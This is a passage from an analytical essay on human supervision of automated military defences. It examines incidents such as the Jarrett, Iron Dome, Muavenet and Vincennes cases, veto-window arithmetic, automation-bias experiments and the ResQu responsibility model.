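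A little arithmetic shows how an early order could have this result. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* puts the Intruder's speed at 340 knots, or about 175 metres a second. American officials said that the target trailed about 2.5 miles behind it, which means that the target would reach any given point 23 seconds after the aircraft. An order given 20 seconds too soon would therefore present the gun with an aircraft where the officer expected a target. (A Japanese official gave the length of the cable as only 100 metres. That would have left a gap of about half a second, and it is hard to believe that anyone would plan live firing on that basis.)

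The gunnery officer meant the gun to fire at the towed target. The aircraft came first, and the gun presumably engaged the first object that met its criteria. Phalanx could fire within two seconds of detecting something, so the captain's main opportunity to intervene was before the order, when he could have asked where the plane was. Later versions have cameras aligned with the barrel, which let an operator see what the gun is pointing at. The sky was clear that day, so one look would probably have been enough to see that the gun was pointing at the plane.

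Mistaken identity also led USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot batteries to shoot down allied jets in 2003, and USS Gettysburg to shoot down a US Navy fighter with a missile in December 2024. In *Five minutes of chaos*, Seck attributes the loss of the fighter to a run of missteps, rushed training and failed equipment.

### Firing again after a hit

In October 1989, the amphibious ships USS El Paso and USS Iwo Jima were exercising about 80 miles south-east of Norfolk, Virginia. Projectiles from El Paso's Phalanx struck two people aboard Iwo Jima, killing the navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor.

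The Navy's first statement, as newspapers reported it, gave no more detail than that. Later accounts add that El Paso had already hit a target drone, and that the gun tracked the drone as it fell and fired again while Iwo Jima was behind the drone. This is plausible, but the evidence for the death and for which gun caused it is stronger than the evidence for the falling drone.

If the later accounts are right, the error came in the assessment after the first burst. A wrecked drone still reflects radar and may still be moving towards the ship, so software that tests only whether an object is approaching can keep treating the wreck as a threat.

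The fall also changes who is in danger. Suppose a drone is 1 km away at a height of 300 metres. The gun points about 17 degrees above the horizon, and rounds that miss climb well clear of nearby ships. When the drone has fallen to 30 metres, the gun points less than 2 degrees above the horizon. A second burst at the same target, seconds after a safe first one, can then kill someone on another ship, because rounds that miss travel close to the surface.

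An order to shoot down the drone contains none of this. The officer who gives it assumes that the gun will stop once the drone is disabled and will never fire at Iwo Jima. In the invented example, the drone would take about eight seconds to fall 300 metres in free fall. A supervisor could stop the gun in that time, but only by noticing that the drone was already disabled and remembering what was behind it, and most people's attention would be on the falling drone.

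### A rule that covers too much

On the evening of 25 March 2018, Hamas, the armed movement that ruled Gaza, fired machine guns in a live-fire exercise, and Iron Dome launched interceptors at the bullets. Sirens sounded in southern Israel, although there were no rockets. Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, counts ten interceptors. The War Zone's *Watch Iron Dome Accidentally Launch 11 Interceptors At Machine Gun Fire* counts eleven and mentions early claims of a rocket barrage from Gaza.

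The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said it had set the system to a very high sensitivity. Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, told reporters that the track had behaved in every way like a ballistic missile heading for Zikim, a community near the border. He denied any human or technical error.

That is a reasonable description of the equipment, which evidently did what its setting allowed. But people chose the setting, so the denial of human error depends on whether they chose well, which in turn depends on what a false alarm costs. Suppose that a rocket would do damage worth $L$ if it landed, that an interceptor costs $C$ and always works, and that a launch against something harmless causes further harm worth $H$. If $p$ is the probability that the track is a real rocket, a launch is worthwhile when

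$$pL > C + (1-p)H$$

which means that the system should launch once $p$ exceeds $(C+H)/(L+H)$.

Ahronheim gives the cost of an interceptor as $50,000. Suppose a rocket would do $5 million of damage, an invented figure. If a false launch wastes only the interceptor, the threshold is 1 per cent. A battery with that setting would fire at many things that aren't rockets, and its commanders would be right to allow it. If a false launch also does $1 million of harm, the threshold rises to 17.5 per cent. As with the merchant ship behind the drone, the best setting depends on which harms the planners include.

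A false alarm that wastes interceptors can also lead to shelling. According to The Times of Israel's *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing* (2018), Israeli tanks responded to one by shelling two Hamas positions. The newspaper thought the army may have mistaken the exercise for an attack, because the IDF's statement referred to fire aimed at Israeli territory.

It is less clear whether anyone could have stopped the interceptors. Asymmetric Dialogue's *Iron Dome Accidentally Launch 11 Interceptors At Machine Gun Fire* (2018), a blog post, quotes Haimovich as saying "we had five seconds to decide". This implies that soldiers either approved the launch or had a chance to prevent it. But they presumably had only the same track that had caused the software's error, and a person who sees only the system's conclusion has little reason to reject it.

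### A weapon that breaks

In October 2007, a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise at Lohatla, an army training area in South Africa, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than a dozen others. Early press reports suggested that the gun's computer may have been at fault, but the South African military later attributed the accident to a mechanical failure.

Lohatla, which writers on autonomous weapons sometimes use as the standard example of a robot turning on its own side, was closer to an industrial accident caused by mechanical failure, if the military's explanation is correct. In that case, better engagement rules would not have prevented the deaths, because no such rules were controlling the gun when it fired.

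A malfunction can also keep the operator from intervening. Jarrett's crew could have switched Phalanx to manual and expected the switch to work, but when the weapon itself has failed, a stop command helps only if it acts on a part that still works. A command sent through a frozen computer won't reach the gun, and cutting the motor won't hold a barrel whose gearing has come loose. The gun may then keep firing until it runs out of ammunition, which Scharre treats as the extreme case for any autonomous weapon.

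### Stray rounds and debris

In January 2024, USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship. The gun hit the right target and the ship was unharmed, but an engagement like this still leaves missed rounds and pieces of the missile in the air.

In *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, Lendon reports an estimate by Carl Schuster, a former US Navy captain, that the gun fired for two or three seconds. At 4,500 rounds a minute, that is between 150 and 225 rounds, nearly all of which would have carried on past the missile or through it. Unlike C-RAM's self-destroying shells, the naval gun's solid rounds keep going until they hit something. When such rounds hit USS Missouri after travelling two or three miles, most only dented the steel, but one penetrated it.

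Schuster also estimated that about 2 per cent of the debris from a subsonic cruise missile like the one Gravely destroyed would reach the ship, depending on the missile's angle, its height and whether the warhead went off. For supersonic and ballistic missiles, he estimated up to 70 per cent. He said large pieces can fly 500 metres, and from about 200 metres they can go through the unarmoured parts of a ship.

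A rough calculation explains the difference. Imagine that the gun breaks up a missile flying 5 metres above the sea. The pieces hit the water after about one second. If the missile was flying at 270 metres a second, roughly the speed that Schuster gave for the Houthi missile, the pieces cover about 270 metres in that time. If it was flying at 800 metres a second, they cover 800 metres. When the gun destroys each missile 500 metres away, the debris of the slow one mostly falls short and the debris of the fast one reaches the ship. (Air resistance shortens both distances, and an exploding warhead throws some pieces upwards, where they stay in the air for longer.)

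These percentages are one analyst's estimates, and the article gives no method for them. They are best used to compare slow and fast missiles. They apply to a ship at sea, where debris falls into the water or on the crew the gun is defending, whereas over a town it falls on people who had no part in the decision to fire.

At the last moment, when only the gun is left, a supervisor can do very little about stray rounds and debris. Stopping the gun would prevent them, but it would also let the missile through. The crew can reduce the danger earlier by intercepting the missile farther out, turning the ship or choosing a weapon that fires fewer rounds.

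### The same error made by people

On 2 October 1992, the American aircraft carrier USS Saratoga fired two live missiles at the Turkish warship Muavenet during an exercise. The case is a useful comparison because people passed on every order and a person pressed the button, with no automatic mode involved.

According to a Naval Safety Command account based on the Navy's court of inquiry, the two ships were on opposing sides in a NATO exercise in the Mediterranean, and a new phase was due to begin at midnight. That evening, an officer in Saratoga's combat direction centre set up a simulated Seasparrow attack on three ships about three miles away, but did not make sure that the sailors who would operate the missiles knew it was a simulation.

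A supervisor woke two of those sailors shortly after 23:30. One thought at first it was an exercise, but the crew had never had an unplanned missile drill in the middle of the night, and the officers sounded urgent. The two men went to the launcher's control room, where they could speak to only one operator in the combat direction centre. That operator had arrived late, spent about five minutes without a headset and received no briefing.

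At 23:53 he asked for permission to "arm and tune" the missiles. He and the men at the launcher took the phrase to mean preparing to fire for real, but the two officers who granted permission, one of them the tactical action officer, did not. One of the men at the launcher then asked whether this was the real thing, and the operator said yes without checking with the officers. The men could also hear jets preparing to take off above them.

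The tactical action officer gave the order to fire at about 00:03, and the first missile launched at 00:04:41. When he heard that it had been fired, he protested that this was an exercise. Both missiles hit Muavenet's bridge seventeen seconds after launch. They killed five people, including the ship's commanding officer, and seriously injured thirteen.

The sailors carried out the order exactly as they had been trained to, and the result was the opposite of what the officers meant. A phrase triggered a trained action, much as a matching track does in automatic mode. The court of inquiry did not blame the man who pressed the button, because he had no independent way to tell a friendly ship from a hostile one. Saratoga's operations department had recently won an award as the best of any carrier on the east coast, so this was not a notably bad crew.

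In the Muavenet accident, several people in Saratoga's crew had to give their approval, and the crew had about fifteen minutes, many times longer than a Phalanx supervisor gets. Yet each person approved something different from what the next person understood. The accident is hard to reconcile with the view that a person in the loop prevents such accidents, and with Scharre's argument that the need for human approval creates a natural fail-safe.

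The Muavenet incident also provides evidence for Scharre's argument, however. A sailor who could see almost nothing of the situation still had doubts and asked about them, whereas a machine following an engagement rule would have fired once the rule's conditions were met. The launcher crew also stopped after firing two of the seven missiles it had assigned, and the officers knew what had happened by the time anyone would have fired a third. This is consistent with Scharre's main claim that autonomy makes failures larger, since a machine will repeat a mistake until somebody interrupts it.

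The court's recommendations included standard phrases and a checklist for drills. It also called for new control equipment that would let the officers in the combat direction centre stop a launch themselves. The officers were in command of the missiles during those fifteen minutes but had no switch to stop a launch.

### When automated forces react to each other

If The War Zone's account of the Jarrett incident is right, smoke led Exeter to warn the other ships, the warning led Missouri to launch chaff, and the chaff set off Jarrett's gun. Each response made sense given what came before it. All the ships were on the same side, so nobody fired back.

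Automated weapons on opposing sides might trigger each other and start a fight that neither commander ordered. For example, two hostile navies might be operating in a narrow strait. One navy's ships automatically fire at any drone that points a targeting radar at them. The other navy's drones automatically switch on a targeting radar when a ship locks on to them, and its shore batteries automatically fire at any ship that attacks a drone. A ship locks on to a drone to get a better look at it. The drone switches on its radar, the ship shoots it down and a battery fires at the ship. Each navy could defend its rules as self-defence, and neither commander could have found the problem by reading only their own side's rules.

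How far such an exchange goes before a person can stop it depends on two things: how many shots each shot provokes in reply, and how many rounds of replies fit into the time that people need to react. If each shot provokes $r$ shots on average, each round takes $T$ seconds and the commanders need $D$ seconds to intervene, the last round before they do so contains about

$$r^{D/T}$$

shots. Suppose that the commanders need 20 seconds and each shot provokes 1.5 in reply. With a new round every 2 seconds, the exchange grows from one shot to about 58 in the tenth round of replies. With a new round every 5 seconds, it reaches only about 5. If each shot provokes only half a shot on average, the whole exchange comes to about two shots at either speed and dies out by itself.

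This model is deliberately crude, but it helps locate the danger. Real forces run out of ammunition and targets, and a commander who expects trouble may switch the system to manual beforehand. A gun that shoots only at incoming missiles gives the enemy very little to respond to, so two ships armed only with Phalanx in automatic mode could sit opposite each other for years without exchanging fire. The risk rises when the rules allow a system to attack whatever launched the missile, or when stray rounds from a defensive gun land on the other side.

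An automated defence can also contribute to an escalation without firing at the enemy, if people respond to what it does. After Iron Dome fired at the machine-gun bullets in 2018, tanks with human crews hit Gaza in response. If soldiers believed that the exercise was an attack, as The Times of Israel suggests, the sirens and interceptors probably made that easier to believe.

Scharre adds that identical weapons can fail identically, a danger with no close equivalent among human crews. In a fleet of 20 ships, for example, each ship's gun might have a 1 per cent chance of firing at a friendly aircraft on any given day. If the faults are independent, at least one gun will do so on about 18 per cent of days, and there is practically no chance that all 20 will do so on the same day. If the 1 per cent instead comes from a single software fault that affects every ship at once, there is still an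 average of one mistaken firing every five days, but all 20 guns fire together on an average of one day in 100 and none does on the other days.

The shared fault is harder to discover because the fleet's record looks cleaner most of the time. Commanders also normally rely on one ship to notice another's mistake, and the shared fault removes that protection. Twenty human gunners would be unlikely to misread the same aircraft in the same way at the same moment.

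Copies of a program fail together only when they meet the conditions that trigger the fault, so twenty guns firing together is the worst case. Ships in one formation may well have the same tracks, unlike ships in different oceans, and an enemy who discovers the fault can deliberately create the triggering conditions for the whole formation. Scharre includes that possibility when he warns of "mass fratricide", in which many weapons turn on their own side. However, once engineers find the fault, one correction repairs every copy.

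Scharre was reasoning from how complex systems fail in general, and he noted in 2016 that the weapons he had in mind mostly did not exist. Another kind of evidence comes from a war game published in 2020 by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The players had to imagine how the machines would behave, so the game makes the danger more credible but does not show how often it would arise in a real crisis.

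## How much time does a supervisor have, and how well do people use it?

A supervisor on the loop can stop a mistaken engagement only during the veto window, which opens when the supervisor could first notice the mistake and closes when nobody can stop the weapon any more. A ship's radar cannot detect a sea-skimming missile until it comes over the horizon, so the whole engagement has to fit into a minute or two. Tracking, identification and the defending missile's flight take up part of that time, and the supervisor has only the rest in which to step in.

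### From the horizon to the ship

The distance at which a radar can first detect a low missile depends on the height of the antenna, $h_a$, and the height of the missile, $h_t$:

$$D \approx 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_a}+\sqrt{h_t}\right)$$

The heights are in metres and $D$ is in kilometres. From a height $h$, the horizon is about $\sqrt{2Rh}$ away, where $R$ is the Earth's radius. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, so they reach a little past the visible horizon. Engineers allow for this by using a radius one-third larger than the real one, which gives the factor of 4.12.

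With an antenna at 25 metres and a missile at 5 metres, the radar horizon is about 30 km away. A missile flying at 311 metres a second (605 knots) covers that distance in about 96 seconds. Mounting the antenna twice as high would add only about 27 seconds. The missile covers the last 1.5 km, where a close-in gun does most of its firing, in less than five seconds.

The crew cannot spend all 96 seconds deciding. Suppose, for illustration, that the radar and software need 20 seconds to form a reliable track and identify it. The crew wants to hit the missile at least 5 km away, and its own missile averages 900 metres a second. The time left for a decision is then

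$$W = \frac{D-r}{v} - \frac{r}{m} - t$$

where $r$ is the closest acceptable distance for the hit, $v$ is the speed of the incoming missile, $m$ is the speed of the defending missile and $t$ is the time for tracking and identification. The table compares the 311-metre-a-second missile with a supersonic one flying at the same height.

| | Missile at 311 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---:|---:|
| From the horizon to 5 km away | 80 s | 28 s |
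| Tracking and identification | −20 s | −20 s |
| Flight of the defending missile | −6 s | −6 s |
| Left for a decision | 54 s | 2 s |

The supersonic missile is about three times as fast as the other, but it leaves the crew less than a twentieth as much time to decide. Tracking and identification take 20 seconds for both missiles. If they took three seconds longer, the deadline for the faster missile would pass before anyone knew what the track was. The crew could shorten the identification or intercept the missile at closer range, but both choices are risky.

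The ship could wait at most 54 seconds before firing. A system in automatic mode fires as soon as the track meets its criteria, so the supervisor may have almost no time to veto the shot. Its designers could build in a delay for the supervisor, but this would leave the ship fewer chances to shoot again. If the crew needs five seconds to check the result of each shot, a ship that launches immediately has time for three attempts, one after another. After a 30-second delay it has time for two, and after the full 54 seconds, only one.

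Calfee's simulation gave each defending missile a 0.7 probability of hitting. If the shots fail independently, the incoming missile would survive three attempts about 3 per cent of the time, two attempts 9 per cent and one attempt 30 per cent. A 30-second veto window that reduces the attempts from three to two therefore raises the chance that a real missile gets through the outer defence from 3 to 9 per cent, though it would still have to get past the close-in gun. That added risk may be acceptable near a busy airport but not in the middle of a raid.

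These deadlines assume the track is a missile. A friendly jet isn't going to hit the ship, so it creates no deadline. But a supervisor who is unsure which it is must decide by the missile's deadline.

### Several tracks at once

If checking one track takes 12 seconds, a supervisor can check four in the 54 seconds before the deadline. If eight missiles cross the horizon together, the supervisor can either check half of them properly or spend less than seven seconds on each. If the missiles are supersonic, the supervisor doesn't have time to check even one.

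When tracks arrive one after another, a supervisor who is falling behind can appear to be in control for some time before missing a deadline. If a new track appears every 10 seconds and each still takes 12 seconds to check, the second track waits 2 seconds for attention, the third waits 4, and so on. The supervisor finishes the first 22 before their deadlines and misses the 23rd, which appears more than three and a half minutes into the attack.

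Slow targets can also overload a supervisor when many arrive together. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 200 seconds to cover 10 km. If each approval takes 15 seconds, one person can approve only 13 shots in that time, so a raid of 40 drones would need four people working in parallel without duplicating each other's work.

A supervisor who only has to veto can skip the obvious missiles and examine the doubtful tracks. That saves a lot of time if something reliably marks the doubtful ones. But a friendly aircraft that the system has misclassified with high confidence won't stand out, and it may be the track that most needs checking.

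### USS Gravely and the Red Sea

USS Gravely shot down a Houthi missile with its Phalanx, a last-ditch gun, on 30 January 2024. A senior defence official confirmed to Navy Times that the missile had come within a nautical mile, but declined to explain why the ship had used the gun. American destroyers in the area had previously intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*, which relays CNN's reporting.

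At about 270 metres a second, a missile covers eight miles in 48 seconds and a nautical mile in 7 seconds. If the earlier missiles flew 5 metres above the water, roughly a minute passed between when a radar could first have detected them and their interception. Gravely's missile would have been above the horizon for about 100 seconds before the gun hit it. Unless the ship detected the missile late, it presumably had time to respond in another way before using the gun.

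Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, offered Navy Times several possible explanations. A low-flying missile might not appear on radar until it was well inside the maximum range of Gravely's longer-range missiles. The ship may also have fired its 5-inch gun and missed. It was unclear whether Gravely carried Evolved Sea Sparrow Missiles or had fired any.

Neither Navy Times nor The War Zone reports whether the Phalanx was in automatic mode, or how long anyone had to stop it. The engagement is therefore evidence of how close a threat can get to a well-equipped ship, but not of whether a supervisor could have stopped the gun in time. If the gun did fire by itself, a supervisor who began to doubt the track at one nautical mile would have had a few seconds at most to intervene.

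The Associated Press reported in June 2024 that sailors in the Red Sea could have only seconds to confirm a launch, confer with other ships and open fire. That fits the arithmetic for a missile the ship detects late, but "only seconds" could mean anything from five to fifty.

The Red Sea was also a fairly mild test of saturation, because crews rarely had to choose which of many tracks to neglect. According to Navy Times, most interceptions up to then had involved one or two targets at a time. Van Tol noted that the Houthi weapons did not seem to be very high-performance, and he thought it was not yet clear how crews would handle coordinated salvos. The War Zone counted at least 68 drones and 19 missiles shot down by American destroyers and aircraft since 19 October 2023, an average of less than one a day.

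### Ukraine and the volume of targets

In Ukraine, the pressure comes more from the number of targets than from their speed. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes Avengers, a Ukrainian system that analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Avengers does not fire weapons. People check the targets and decide which are worth scarce ammunition, and the article raises the question of when exhausted analysts begin to approve recommendations they cannot meaningfully examine.

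Twelve thousand targets a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night. If each takes five minutes to check, the work takes 1,000 hours a week, or about six people on duty at all times. An army could staff that, so the total doesn't prove that anyone is overloaded. Whether analysts are overloaded depends on how many there are and how long they take, and the article gives neither figure. Targets also tend to arrive in bursts during an offensive, when the analysts are probably most tired.

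The article says that observers have already seen this kind of rubber-stamping in Gaza. Citing the Washington Post, however, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that early reports were probably wrong to claim that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that suggests people to target, had only seconds for each decision. They think the system's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the problem would lie in the commanders' settings rather than the analysts' reviews, much as with Iron Dome's sensitivity in 2018.

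Kahn and colleagues also describe an American system, Maven, with which about twenty people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. If the output is the same, each person is now responsible for about a hundred times as much of it. Some of the work that software has taken over was clerical and didn't need people, but some of the original staff presumably also noticed mistakes.

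Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, is designed to find and destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval in a saturation attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents, because a supervised system can fire within fractions of a second. The number of drones supports this argument better than their speed does, since a slow drone leaves time for a human decision. The argument also depends on there being few friendly aircraft in the area, because a human then has fewer mistakes to catch.

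### Watching, approving and vetoing

A supervisor has the full time budget only if they are paying attention when the track appears. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth studied why the Royal Air Force's radar operators missed signals on long watches. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far as usual. Within the first half hour, they got noticeably worse at spotting the jumps. Many supervisors of defensive weapons have a harder version of this task, because they may never see a real mistaken engagement in their whole career.

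Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared approval with veto in a 2002 experiment. Twelve people each controlled one, two or four simulated drones in a search for targets. Sometimes they flew the drones manually, sometimes the software proposed actions and needed their consent, and sometimes it acted unless they objected. The decision aid was always right in half the conditions and right 95 per cent of the time in the other half, and participants were not told which they had. They performed clearly better when the software needed their consent than when they flew manually or could only veto its actions.

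The experiment had only twelve participants, and they were not air-defence crews in combat. Delays also mattered less in their task. A drone loses some time if a person is late to approve its search pattern, but a ship may be hit if a person is late to approve the last shot at an incoming missile. The experiment is good evidence that people supervise better when the system requires them to act, but weaker evidence that a ship should use that arrangement in the last ten seconds.

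In a 2007 experiment, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had eighteen participants match weapons to enemy targets in a command-and-control simulation, helped by software that was sometimes wrong. Some forms of help organised the information, while others recommended a decision. Reliable help made people faster. But when the more reliable of two versions of the software made a mistake, people's accuracy fell more if it was recommending decisions than if it was only organising information. The participants seem to have stopped checking the recommendations because they were usually good.

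For a gun supervisor, this suggests a display that shows why the system classified a track as hostile (its speed, height and lack of response, for example) as well as the classification itself. Information takes time to read, so a supervisor who can use five facts about a track in 54 seconds may be able to use only one in 4 seconds. The most useful one would probably be a clear picture of the target.

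### Agreeing with a machine that is wrong

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, which tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. The researchers mention the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 among their reasons for studying the subject. Participants learned which features distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy ones and practised five times with feedback. They then judged ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

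People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

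Switching is an awkward measure of bias because it is often the right thing to do. During practice, with no time limit, participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 aircraft right, and guessing would have given 2.5. A person who knows they are guessing has good reason to take advice from anyone who might know better. The study clearly shows who is more willing to change their mind, but it is less clear who is wrong to do so.

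Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who had some military training. The course director invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the task in May 2025. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They counted only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could check the answer against the guide. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent.

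Those percentages include the rounds in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets also had more chances to go wrong, because wrong advice contradicts only a person who started with the right answer, and the cadets got 77 per cent right in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the public. If those scores are a rough guide to the later rounds, the cadets gave up a correct answer about a tenth of the time when wrong advice contradicted it, and the public about a third.

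The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the same rounds, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is hard to believe, because the advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, and people would have had to reject nearly all the correct advice they received. The count probably includes many rounds in which the person's first answer was already right and there was nothing to change.

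Kahn and colleagues cautiously credit the cadets' training, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were better at recognising the aircraft to begin with, although the statistical adjustment did not find that this explained the gap. They also took the test three years after the public did, and AI chatbots became widely familiar in between. One result supports the idea that the cadets used advice more thoughtfully. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still in testing, whereas this made almost no difference to the matched public sample.

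None of these experiments tested trained crews at a working air-defence console. The West Point cadets, future officers who had completed basic training, come closest. But they were in an easier position than a weapon supervisor, because they had to give their own answer before seeing the machine's. The supervisor of a gun in automatic mode usually sees the system's classification first and may never form a separate opinion. The rate of uncritical agreement on a ship could therefore be well above the cadets' rate, although a crew that knows its own system well might do better. The cadet experiment also could not measure another kind of automation bias, which is failing to act when the machine gives no warning.

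A highly reliable system makes such agreement more likely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Agreeing may even be sensible from the supervisor's point of view. Suppose a system picks the wrong target once in 1,000 engagements, and its supervisor would catch 80 per cent of its mistakes but, under pressure, would also wrongly stop 5 per cent of its correct engagements. Over 1,000 engagements, the supervisor would stop about 50 correct engagements and, on average, 0.8 mistaken ones, so more than 98 per cent of the vetoes would be errors.

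Based on these numbers, a navy might tell its supervisors not to veto engagements. It might equally decide that the vetoes are worth having, because shooting down an airliner is so much worse than missing one threat to a ship with other layers of defence. The better option is to give supervisors evidence the system lacks, such as a camera picture or a flight schedule, which lowers the 5 per cent figure and raises the 80 per cent figure.

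### Measuring the person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, tried to put a number on how much a person contributes to the outcome. Their measure uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For an outcome that happens with probability $p$ and otherwise doesn't, the entropy is

$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

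A fair coin has an entropy of 1, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. In the model's simplest version for weapons, the software classifies an object ($Y$) and the person then decides, which settles whether the weapon engages it ($Z$). The person's share is

$$\text{Resp}(Z)=\frac{H(Z\mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

The top line is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who already knows what the machine concluded. The bottom line is the total uncertainty. If the machine's conclusion tells you exactly what will happen, the person's share is 0, and if it tells you nothing, the share is 1. (The full version of the model replaces $Y$ with everything the automation measured, inferred and chose.)

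For example, if a system is equally likely to fire or hold, the total uncertainty is 1. The operator's share then equals the uncertainty that remains once the machine's choice is known. This is about 0.29 if the operator departs from that choice at random in 5 per cent of cases, and about 0.08 if the operator does so in 1 per cent.

Douer and Meyer considered a more realistic case in which a fifth of the objects are real targets and the operator makes the best possible use of the machine's classification. The result depends mostly on how well the person and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. The person's share drops below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as good at this, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as good. If they are equally good and both make the distinction reliably, the person's share is between 40 and 60 per cent.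 A person who weighs the consequences of a mistake very differently from the machine's designers will rely on the machine less, which raises the person's share even if the machine is much better at identifying targets.

This is a precise version of the worry about a supervisor who always agrees. It also means that a low share need not be anyone's fault, since the operators in this calculation are perfectly rational.

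Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model in two laboratory experiments in which participants sorted items with help from classification systems of varying quality. The predictions correlated strongly with the share of responsibility people actually took and with how responsible they felt. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had an excellent system, who relied on it too little and took on more responsibility than was best. This is the opposite of automation bias, and a supervisor who intervenes too much can also do harm. However, the task was much simpler than supervising a weapon, and nobody was in danger.

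The 2018 paper also concludes that being in the loop and being on the loop can give the person the same share, because the same information flows between person and machine in both. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the model leaves out time, and this omission changes the result when the veto window is short. Suppose the operator from the earlier example, who disagrees with the machine in 5 per cent of cases, has time to act in only one engagement out of five. On the loop, the machine's decision stands whenever time runs out, so the operator changes the outcome in only 1 per cent of cases and the share falls from 0.29 to 0.08. In the loop, the weapon holds fire whenever time runs out, and the share rises to about 0.83 because the machine's conclusion is no longer a good predictor of whether the weapon will fire.

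Most of the second operator's share of 0.83 comes from failing to answer in time, so it does not mean that this operator had ten times as much control. The formula does not distinguish missed deadlines from considered refusals, or good judgement from bad. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would have a share of 1, while one who always did the opposite of its recommendation would have a share of 0, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict the outcome perfectly.

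The measure is also an average over many engagements, so it does not show who caused a particular death, and this causal share is defined separately from legal and moral responsibility. It assumes that the person, the machine and the surroundings stay the same over time, but crews get tired, learn and change their settings. It also attributes everything in the software to the machine. A captain who approved an overly broad rule six months earlier may have influenced what the gun fires at more than anyone else, but the formula counts that influence as the machine's.

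## Why did supervisors not prevent the mistaken shootdowns of 1988, 2003 and 2024?

Supervisors did not stop these shootdowns because they believed the aircraft were hostile, and in most cases they made the decision to fire. The captain of USS Vincennes chose to engage Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988. A Patriot crew launched at a British Tornado in March 2003, and the captain of USS Gettysburg chose to engage two US Navy fighters in December 2024. The exception may be the US Navy F/A-18 that a Patriot unit shot down in April 2003. According to one account, an officer meant only to get the system ready, but it fired. Where investigators published a figure, the crews had one to five minutes to decide. That is far longer than a Phalanx supervisor gets, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation.

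### USS Vincennes, 1988

The Navy had learned from the attack on USS Stark that waiting could be fatal. It then gave commanders in the Persian Gulf revised rules and stressed that they did not have to be shot at before responding, according to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). It also warned airlines that aircraft that ignored radio calls might be at risk.

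On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The airport was also a military airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Intelligence reports had warned of a possible attack around the 4 July weekend. The airliner left 27 minutes late and flew three or four miles from the centre of its air corridor. On Vincennes, one gun had jammed, and a full-rudder turn at 30 knots made the ship lean sharply. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after he learned of the aircraft.

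In 1988, a sailor on the USS Vincennes picked up a military transponder code that Iranian F-14s used, and reported the airliner as an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. It may have come from another aircraft, because the sailor had set the equipment to listen for replies from around the airport, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away.

A sailor also reported that the airliner was descending, though it was climbing and had passed 13,000 feet by the time the ship fired. Three others agreed with him, but it is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. The ship's two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

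Aegis had measured the airliner's altitude correctly, and the official investigators could not explain why the crew misread it. Ding's *Machine Failing* suggests that the crew may have mistaken the airliner's decreasing distance for decreasing altitude, or may have looked up the wrong aircraft. According to a reconstruction by Navy captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, the software changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, a number that another ship had entered, and then gave 4474 to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then requested the altitude of track 4474 would have received the correct altitude of the American aircraft, which was descending.

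The Navy and Congress preferred a psychological explanation called "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack misread information that doesn't fit that expectation. Later studies put more blame on information overload and awkward displays. The two explanations are compatible, because a crew that expected an F-14 had little reason to question a report that the aircraft was descending, and the display made the report hard to check.

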